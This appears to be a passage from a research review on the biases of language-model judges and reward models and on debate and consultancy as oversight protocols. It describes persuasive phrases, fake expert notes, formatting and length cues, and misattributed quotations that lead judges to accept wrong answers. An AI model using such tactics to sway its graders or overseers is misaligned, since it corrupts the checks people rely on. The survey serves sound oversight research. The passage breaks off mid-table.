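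Direct tests, by contrast, suggest that style has little effect on scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) edited existing solutions and rescored them with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, without running a search. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Changes to the logic had larger but uneven effects. Attaching a solution to an unrelated question usually cut its Skywork score by about 0.8 but mostly left its Qwen score high. Inserting false assumptions cut some Qwen scores to almost nothing and left many others nearly unchanged, while Skywork's penalties were weaker overall. A search guided by the Qwen verifier could therefore keep a solution that answers the wrong question, even if the Skywork verifier would reject it.

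## What makes wrong answers convincing to language-model judges?

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a solution hardly changed the scores that two process reward models gave it. Other judges are easier to sway, particularly language models prompted to grade or compare finished answers. Such a judge may accept a wrong answer because it rewards something irrelevant to correctness, such as length, or because it misses the mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call the first a judgment bias and the second a judgment error. Researchers have mostly studied biases, because they can easily add a feature to an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

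### Length, formatting, confidence and citations

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of replies in which people had marked one as better. To test a stylistic feature, they had one language model add it to the worse reply and remove it from the better one, and had a second model check that the better reply was still better. They then took the pairs that a judge had originally got right and counted how many it now got wrong. They tested 18 judges, 11 that write out their verdicts and 7 reward models. These are the results for five of them:

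| Judge | Worse reply is longer | Cites an authority | Has neater formatting | Sounds more certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 28% | 41% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 3% | 22% | 6% |
| Skywork-Reward (older, 8B) | 22% | 7% | 47% | 22% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 16% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

Some of these reversals are just instability. Over all twelve biases in the benchmark, the changes made 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. A verdict counts as correct here if it agrees with people's preferences, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a judge prefers a false answer to a true one.

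*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also found a strong preference for formatting. Five judges saw pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the markdown version in 73% to 97% of a 30-pair sample, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The judges differed more on length. When one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer one, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

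Judges from late 2026 no longer show some of these biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They subtracted the share of verdicts that change when a judge is given the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6 for any newer one. All five newer judges penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded.

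The judges also tended to stop preferring a better answer when it contained a made-up citation. That may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. But it means a wrong answer with no persuasive features of its own can win because the right one is padded or cites something odd.

Emotional tone still affected the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and whether a verdict changed depended mostly on the particular rewrite. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so a second judge would often make the same mistake. However, the judges were comparing two correct answers that differed only in clarity, which the rewriting may also have reduced.

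The study also covered eight cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. In most tests, these judges changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Irrelevant features therefore mostly decided close calls. But emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts, as did a citation on the better answer.

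### Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematics solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added openly persuasive phrases to wrong answers. They took up to 100 questions from each of six sets of mathematics problems and had GPT-4o write a solution to each with a deliberate mistake in the arithmetic, logic or notation. People checked the solutions. Fourteen language-model judges then graded them from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive phrase of one of seven kinds. The mathematics was the same in both versions.

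The table shows the average change in score over the six problem sets for the four judges whose results the paper presents in most detail.

| Kind of phrase | What it tells the judge | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | You have approved of this reasoning before | +2.4% | +4.0% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | I worked hard and trust you to reflect that | +2.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
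| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | +1.5% | +1.1% | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked this | +1.4% | +0.9% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the point | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | +1.4% | −0.4% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Pity | I wrote this in difficult circumstances | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

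Hwang and colleagues report larger averages, such as 3.55% for consistency, because they average only the cases where the score rose. When every case is included, the phrases slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores overall, raising them in only 14 of 42 combinations of phrase and problem set. The largest increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one set rose from 3.88 to 4.19.

Combining two phrases had a bigger effect. Consistency and identity together raised Qwen2.5 14B's scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the problem set. The phrases raised scores more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion-parameter one, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini, so larger judges were not reliably safer. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some phrases, including consistency, but did little against identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason before grading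 tended to make things worse, because it incorporated the persuasive phrase into its reasoning.

Even so, the phrases mattered less than the judges' ordinary leniency. On one set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions an average of 4.20 out of 5 without any persuasive phrases, and GPT-4o gave them 2.92. A phrase that adds a tenth of a point will put a wrong solution first only if that solution already scored close to the best correct one.

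The pairwise test results fit this. Qwen2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, preferring solution A 36% of the time and solution B 41% of the time. Adding a consistency phrase to solution A raised its share to 42%. Nearly all of that gain came from ties, since solution B's share fell only to 40.5%.

### Reasons that leave out the cue, and evidence that doesn't settle the verdict

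Reading a judge's reasons may not reveal what swayed it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges on pairs of answers to everyday questions. When a line in the prompt dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when those labels were swapped. The judges never mentioned the labels in their reasons, which praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

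False claims can sway a judge even when it can check the facts for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, tools to run code, query databases and inspect what an agent had done. They added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent.

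In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. Both judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the cases where the note corrected a mistake from 30% to 12%.

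The 40% figure probably overstates the danger to best-of-n. Brown and colleagues put the note in the judge's instructions, which a candidate answer can't change. When they put it in the agent's record instead, the effect was about half as large. A wrong answer also needs the judge's approval to be selected, and on four of the five sets of tasks (all but the software problems in SWE-bench Verified), the note was better at making judges reject good work than approve bad work.

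### Mistakes that judges miss without any persuasion

Inserted phrases are a poor guide to how a model is convincing when it is merely wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied ordinary mistakes. They took answers from seven models, along with the explanation each model gave, and asked three small judges whether each answer was correct. They separated the wrong answers that a judge rejected on seeing only the final answer from those it accepted. These are the shares that the judges rejected once they could read the explanation, for two of the models on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark:

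| Model that wrote the answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers first rejected | Wrong answers first accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 84% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 28% | 5% |

When shown the explanation, the judges accepted most of the wrong DeepSeek-V3 answers that they had rejected without it. The two conditions also differed in whether the judges could reason before answering, which they could do only when they saw the answer alone. But the judges still caught most of OLMo2's mistakes under the same procedure.

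This resembles Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger models pass unit tests more often. In both cases, the stronger model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on questions that the judge may not be able to answer either. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct, because the answer key has faults, and these would make up a larger share of a strong model's few errors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences adds to the problem by making wrong explanations more fluent. After one model had this training, judges caught fewer of its mistakes in school word problems, but it also made fewer mistakes, so the mistakes before and after training came from different sets of questions.

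A better test of fluency is to keep the mistake and change only the style. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional tone, or more simply. On MATH-500, judges caught 2 to 9 percentage points more of the wrong answers when the explanations were in numbered steps. On the school word problems, all three styles made judges somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the jacket example, numbered steps could therefore have made candidate 4 more convincing or its false second step easier to see.

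### When does a judge's bias change which answer wins?

A judge's bias can change which answer wins only if the candidates differ in the feature the judge favours. Most of Hwang and colleagues' phrases would not normally appear in any candidate, because solving a mathematics problem does not involve reminding the judge what it approved of last time. Ordinary samples do, however, differ in length, formatting and confident wording.

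How the feature relates to correctness also matters. Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and the judge gives 1 point for correctness and 2 points for a confident tone. In both cases below, 20% of wrong answers sound confident. In the first case, 20% of correct answers do too. In the second, only 1% of correct answers do, perhaps because the right answer needs caveats.

| n | Accuracy, tone equally common | Accuracy, tone rare in correct answers | Accuracy if the judge ignores tone |
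| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 64% | 55% | 87% |
| 16 | 76% | 18% | more than 99% |
| 64 | more than 99% | 23% | more than 99% |

In the first case, the bias only slows the improvement. In the second, sampling nearly always produces a confident wrong answer long before a confident correct one. An experiment that adds a confident tone to answers would measure the same bias in both cases.

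*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives a real example close to the first case. A small model answered school word problems correctly 20.9% of the time. Choosing the best of 32 answers with a verifier that checked only their format raised accuracy to 21.3%, while a perfect verifier raised it to 77.2%. Format was only weakly related to correctness in these answers, so selecting on it barely changed accuracy.

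Longer answers can be less likely to be correct. Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude judge that rewards verbosity, and its four top-rated answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer on all five sets of tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses "choose the shortest" as a selection rule, because many wrong answers are long records of a model trying one idea after another. A judge that rewards length would therefore harm best-of-n selection, and recent judges may be right to penalise padding.

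Researchers could test whether selection favours persuasive style by drawing many answers to each question, recording each answer's features and correctness, and comparing the wrong answers that win with the wrong answers that lose. They could then rewrite the same candidates so that all of them share the feature being tested, and select again. If accuracy rises, the judge's preference for that feature had been leading it to choose wrong answers over correct ones. Showing the winning wrong answers to a different judge, or to people, would test claim (c), that they are more convincing in general.

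Gui and colleagues found six combinations of judge and task set in which the top-rated answers were worse than average, all of them on short Python tasks. The top-rated wrong programs in these combinations looked polished. They were about 13% longer, more often contained a documentation comment, and more often had an explanation outside the code. They were also more likely to be valid Python and to define the function the task asked for, which are signs of competence as well as polish. Gui and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that the polish caused the high scores.

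The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Among Llama 3 8B's programs, those that one judge, Eurus, rated highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among Claude 3 Haiku's, its top-rated programs were correct 13 points less often than average.

Gui and colleagues found one clear failure in mathematics, and it didn't involve polish. When a reward model called Tulu scored answers without seeing the questions, accuracy fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256. The answers it rated highest were shorter than usual. No clear decline remained when the researchers restored the normal chat format with a placeholder for the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Zhu and colleagues also selected answers by the base model's own confidence, which didn't consistently make mistakes harder or easier for judges to catch.

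Wrong answers that experimenters construct can also differ in kind from those that models write. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), some constructed answers denied that an event in a video had happened, and others got its content wrong. The verifiers that did best on the denials were not the best on the content errors. Of 100 wrong answers that a model produced by itself, 73 were content errors and 3 were denials.

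### Choosing among written proofs

A proof in ordinary language has no final number to check, so the judge can assess only the argument. If judges responded mostly to persuasive style, they would probably be bad at selecting correct proofs.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared ways for o4-mini to choose among eight proofs it had written for each problem. Human graders determined which proofs were correct. In the simplest method, o4-mini labelled each proof correct or incorrect and kept one of those labelled correct. In another, it graded each proof from 0 to 7. In the others, it compared proofs in pairs, either in a knockout tournament or over several rounds that gave each proof a rating based on its wins. Comparing pairs worked better than judging each proof separately, and over 134 problems, the ratings from several rounds raised accuracy by 17%.

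This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model choosing between arguments will generally pick the slickest one. Selection helped even though the same model wrote and judged the proofs, so the judge might well have had the same misunderstandings as the writer. But eight proofs per problem are too few to reveal a weakness that appears only in the very highest-scored answers, and the wrong proofs that were selected may still have been the more convincing ones.

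*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested ways to improve such judges. Judging a whole proof at once worked better than asking about each step separately. Giving the judge a marking scheme or a reference proof led to a small improvement that was not significant. Averaging the scores of several judges generally did no better than using the best single judge. This may be because the other judges were weaker, or because all of them accepted many of the same wrong proofs.

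## What happened when arguments were selected for persuasiveness?

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected arguments only for how well they persuaded a judge, whereas o4-mini was trying to pick a correct proof from among its own. They then checked whether the judge reached the right answer. Stronger selection made the judge less accurate when it heard only one side, but more accurate when it heard both.

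### Stories that the judge can't read

The questions test understanding of science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers limited to 45 seconds answered correctly. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

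The judge sees the question and both answers but not the story. It has to rely on language models that have read the story and argue for an answer assigned to them.

Consultancy and debate both last three rounds. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge questions it between rounds. Half of all consultants defend the correct answer, so the judge learns nothing from which answer a consultant defends. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. They write at the same time, and from the second round on, each can attack what the other wrote earlier. Consultants get 300 words per round and debaters get 150 each, so the judge reads at most 900 words either way.

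The models can quote the story. A program checks whether each quotation matches the text word for word and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

To make a model more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 drafts of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, read each draft and estimated how likely the defended answer was to be right. The draft with the highest estimate went to the judge. In a debate, the opponent's argument for that round didn't exist yet, so GPT-4-Turbo ranked the drafts against a placeholder that asserted the other answer. Selection happened in every round, so the total selection was stronger than a single choice among the drafts. With 16 drafts per argument, three rounds add up to about 5.5 nats of KL divergence, as much as picking the best of about 670 complete sets of arguments.

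The advocates were mainly GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, and the experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024. Current models are several generations newer, so the percentages may no longer apply.

### Win rate and Elo

An advocate's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer the advocate defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results.

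Elo, a rating system from chess, turns win rates against different opponents into one number per debater. If A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Khan and colleagues rated debaters on a scale where one that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. They set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft to zero. Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones, and the difference between them is the advantage of arguing for the truth. If a model debates a copy of itself and the judge is right 76% of the time, this advantage is about 200 points.

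### With one advocate, accuracy fell

Since half of consultants defend the correct answer, the judge's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ · (win rate of right consultants) + ½ · (1 − win rate of wrong consultants)

Accuracy therefore falls whenever the win rate of wrong consultants rises by more percentage points than that of right ones, and this happened as the number of drafts grew. When GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 drafts, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 54% of the time. By the formula, right consultants won only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

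Part of this decline is arithmetic. A judge that agrees with every consultant is right half the time. If consultants win a share W of cases, and W is above one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − W. That limit is 75% when consultants win three quarters of the time and 60% when they win nine tenths. Any method that makes consultants persuasive enough on both sides will therefore lower accuracy, whether or not it favours false answers.

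### With two advocates, accuracy rose

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models, varying the number of drafts and sometimes having another model criticise a draft before a rewrite. GPT-4-Turbo judged 40 matches, each covering 291 questions. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

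The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the choice of model affected a debater's rating most. Accuracy and persuasiveness still rose together when Khan and colleagues looked only at Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that used best-of-n, but two models are limited evidence.

The selected arguments also persuaded judges that were not used to select them. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 73% when Claude 2.1 was, and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Because these win rates combine arguments for right and wrong answers, they are only indirect evidence about claim (c), that selected wrong answers are more convincing in general.

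Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off beyond 16 drafts, but they also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is. It was 0.4 for a single draft, 0.8 for up to 16 drafts and 1.0 for 32. The higher temperature may have made the drafts worse, which could have hidden a benefit from generating more of them.

Temperature doesn't explain the whole plateau, however. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results with 16 drafts against versions of itself with fewer or more:

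| Opponent's drafts | Opponent's temperature | Wins for the 16-draft version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.8 | 53.4% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 50.4% |
| 32 | 1.0 | 50.5% |

Going from 8 drafts to 16 at the same temperature made almost no difference. With 291 questions per match, a gain of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

A similar experiment with Claude 2, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), found that making debaters more persuasive had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Two debaters each wrote one argument about a hidden story without seeing the other's. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both raised the debaters' Elo. Radhakrishnan suspects that the models were too weak for this to improve accuracy. Another possible reason is that the debaters never replied to each other, so the judge saw no rebuttals.

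### People as judges

Khan and colleagues also tested 21 people they had chosen for agreeing with other judges and explaining their decisions well. GPT-4-Turbo played the advocates and wrote 16 drafts of each argument.

| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge answered 92.5% correctly when it could read the story itself. The figures for consultancy and debate come from only 47 questions, so the model judge's improvement from 48% to 54% amounts to about three questions. The larger gap between consultancy and debate is better supported, because it also appeared on 400 questions with other model judges. In a small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, debate still beat consultancy without any selection for persuasiveness.

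Human judges did much better than the model judge in consultancy, but they still chose the wrong answer 22% of the time, compared with 12% in debate. Khan and colleagues read all 161 mistaken verdicts and found that in 74% of those from consultancy, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal evidence against its own answer.

One consultant had to argue that a man nobody in a town had heard of was using a false name. It quoted townspeople who didn't recognise the name and left out a line about centuries of travel between stars that showed he came from space. When the judge asked whether he might be a visitor from space, the consultant gave more quotations from townspeople, and the judge narrowly chose the wrong answer. In debates, mistakes most often happened because the debater defending the truth had picked poor quotations.

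The human results support debate over consultancy, but they don't show that selection makes people more accurate. Khan and colleagues never tested human judges on a fixed set of questions while varying the number of drafts. In eight rounds of human testing with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without live questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, and the first round used no selection.

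People judged less accurately when weaker models debated. But the two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16, produced almost the same results with human judges, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Selecting arguments that convince a model may therefore do less to convince people.

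### Does training for honesty explain the result?

Khan and colleagues suggest that selection favoured consultants arguing for false answers because training on human feedback makes a model good at arguing for true answers and poor at arguing for false ones. A first draft arguing for a true answer is then already close to the model's best, while selection can greatly improve on one arguing for a false answer.

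Some of Khan and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation. Models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. A scorer choosing among 16 drafts will discard the concessions, which may partly explain why consultants arguing for wrong answers gained. In debates, scores also varied more among drafts for wrong answers, and best-of-n gains more when scores vary more. Khan and colleagues think they varied more because many of the drafts were poor, and selection could remove those. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also gives the explanation some support, as its title indicates.

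But the explanation is incomplete, because the debaters had the same training and the same uneven drafts, yet selection increased the advantage of arguing for the truth. The selection step was also much the same in both protocols, since debaters' drafts competed against a placeholder. The more important difference is probably what the judge saw afterwards. A wrong consultant can quote only the passages that support its answer, whereas a wrong debater faces an opponent that can quote the others. The result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is consistent with this. Switching from consultancy to debate made judges accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

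The contrast also depends partly on how one measures persuasiveness. In a made-up example, selection raises the win rate of right consultants from 90% to 97% and of wrong ones from 60% to 75%. Wrong consultants gain 15 points and right ones 7, so accuracy falls from 65% to 61%. But right consultants gain more when persuasiveness is measured by the odds of winning, which rise from 9 to about 32 for right consultants and from 1.5 to 3 for wrong ones.

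In his post *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger expects the consultants in this experiment to show the same pattern. Elo measures odds, so comparing consultants' win rates with debaters' Elo exaggerates the difference between the protocols. But the change of scale can't explain why the judge's accuracy fell under one protocol and rose under the other, since accuracy means the same thing under both.

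Roger also thinks that consultancy does badly mostly because the judge is noisy, but a result from Khan and colleagues counts against this. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts several times and took the majority verdict, which removes errors that vary from one reading to the next. Accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. The judge's mistakes about consultants therefore mostly recurred across readings, like the bias that survives rescoring.

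### How much depends on the quotations?

Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together, using 16 drafts each time. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate in both protocols, because models defending wrong answers could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding the models' arguments to them helped the wrong side more than the right one.

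The labels on quotations help only if the judge uses them. With Khan and colleagues' first prompts, the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After they rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more explicitly, marking the wrong debater's quotations as unverified raised the judge's accuracy, and marking the right debater's as unverified lowered it. Model judges still sometimes accepted quotations they had been told not to trust.

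A genuine quotation can also mislead. In one story, two characters tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the other is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. A debater assigned the wrong answer quoted the scout's words as if Paul had spoken them. The program verified the quotation because the words appear in the story. The other debater pointed out the mistake but couldn't prove it with the lines it quoted, and the human judge leaned towards the wrong answer.

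Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where advocates can give the judge verified evidence. If nobody could check the quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. In ordinary best-of-n, the judge often has only the candidate's own text.

### Selecting within one side and across sides

Each advocate in these experiments has a fixed answer, so selecting among its drafts can make the case for that answer more persuasive but can't change the answer itself. In ordinary best-of-n, the candidates can give different answers, so the result depends on whether the highest-scoring draft for the true answer beats the highest-scoring draft for a false one.

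The two kinds of selection can give opposite results with the same drafts and the same judge. Suppose a model writes four drafts for each answer, and the judge accepts an answer if it rates that answer more than 50% likely to be right.

| Answer defended | Judge's probability after reading each draft |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.80, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.10, 0.35, 0.62, 0.85 |

If each consultant submits a random draft, the judge always accepts the correct answer and accepts the wrong one half the time, so it is right 75% of the time. If each consultant submits its best draft, the judge accepts both answers and its accuracy drops to 50%. But if a program pools all eight drafts and returns the highest-scored one, it returns the correct answer, which scored 0.93.

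If the best wrong draft scored 0.95 instead of 0.85, the consultancy results would stay the same, but the pooled selection would return the wrong answer. The fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found in consultancy is therefore evidence that selection makes false answers harder to reject when a judge sees them alone. It doesn't establish claim (b) for ordinary best-of-n, where false answers must also outscore the true ones to be selected.

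The debate results don't transfer directly either. Ordinary candidates may disagree, as debaters do, but they can't reply to one another. The number of candidates on each side also varies with how often the base model gets the question right.

Roger's proposal, open consultancy, is closer to best-of-n. A model chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. If the model can accurately predict how convincing its best case for each answer would be, it will choose the true answer exactly when that answer has the more convincing case. Roger gives a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on these reading questions.

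A commenter on the post objected that the true answer won't necessarily have the stronger case when the judge hears only one side, as in consultancy. An expert could write plausible proofs both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who knew too little might accept whichever one they saw. A judge who saw both would have to choose between them. Another commenter, who had worked on debate experiments, explained that researchers assign the true and false sides equally often to measure how much a protocol helps the judge, and wouldn't run consultancy that way in practice.

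The results also depend on the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answers, partly because models would otherwise give up defending the wrong answers. Their advocates also always knew more than the judge. In earlier trials, GPT-4 was both debater and judge on ten sets of questions without a hidden text, and debate made it less accurate than answering directly on nine of the ten. Debates between GPT-4 models didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either.

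## Does an opponent's reply protect the judge in other experiments?

Khan and colleagues tested debate on stories that the judge couldn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the judge again lacked a text that the advocates could quote. In the other six, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Those six covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science, questions written to trick language models, and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

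When the researchers assigned the sides, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline, because an assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it on the questions with a hidden text for every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The researchers give those two negative results less weight, because Gemma 7B is probably too weak a judge to be informative and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

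In the main debates, each debater wrote four drafts of every argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the one it judged most persuasive. Using one draft instead of four hardly changed the judge's accuracy. This was a weaker test than the one by Khan and colleagues, because choosing among four drafts in each of three rounds adds up to about 1.9 nats of KL divergence, compared with 5.5 nats for their sixteen drafts per round. The same model wrote and chose the drafts, so it may not have picked the ones the judge would find most persuasive. The researchers varied the number of drafts only in debate, so they did not test whether selection makes a lone consultant more misleading.

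Stronger debaters helped the judge only modestly. In one-round debates among five debaters of different strength, the judge was more accurate on the hidden-text questions when the debaters were rated higher. On the other text questions, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Every debater found it easier to defend the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating, whereas it did for Khan and colleagues.

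An opponent's reply can also be correct and still not change the verdict. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. Often it chose the wrong answer even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the argument for it.

### When the consultant chooses its own side

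Experiments that assign sides are a poor model of ordinary best-of-n, where nobody tells the base model which answer to defend. There, the model mostly generates arguments for answers it treats as true, and the wrong candidates are largely its own mistakes, which cluster on questions that are hard for it.

Roger's open consultancy comes closer. Kenton and colleagues approximated it using consultancies they had already generated. They asked the consultant model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which its assigned side matched its own answer. The model answered 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions correctly. This version leaves out the training in Roger's full proposal.

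The judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In the notation used earlier for verifiers, t/f was close to 1, so the judge's approval gave almost no information about whether the answer was right.

The researchers then did the same with debate, treating the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as if it had chosen that side. Judges followed this debater less often than they had followed the consultant. They were slightly less accurate when the debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. The table uses made-up acceptance rates to show the effect such a trade-off can have when the model chooses correctly 84% of the time.

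| Protocol | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 75% | 89% |

The debate judge is less accurate overall because it rejects more right answers, and right answers are common. But an answer it accepts is more likely to be right. The consultancy judge would be more accurate if it accepted every answer, which would make it right 84% of the time. The high share of right answers may also explain why open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate on the hidden-text questions, even though judges in consultancy noticed fewer of the wrong choices. For anyone using a judge to filter out false answers, the last column matters more than overall accuracy.

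Consultants arguing for wrong answers were also more convincing when they chose their side than when the researchers assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned sides make false answers look easier to reject than they are in practice. But in this setup, as in ordinary consultancy, a wrong answer never has to outscore a right one.

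### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a setup in which one copy of a strong model solves a problem and another copy reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defends its solution and there is no critic. The problems are 976 competitive-programming tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the judge can see each problem in full.

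The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its identifications that are right. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it identifies no incorrect solutions.

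The last two columns below show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself, based on a review of the judges' reasoning.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
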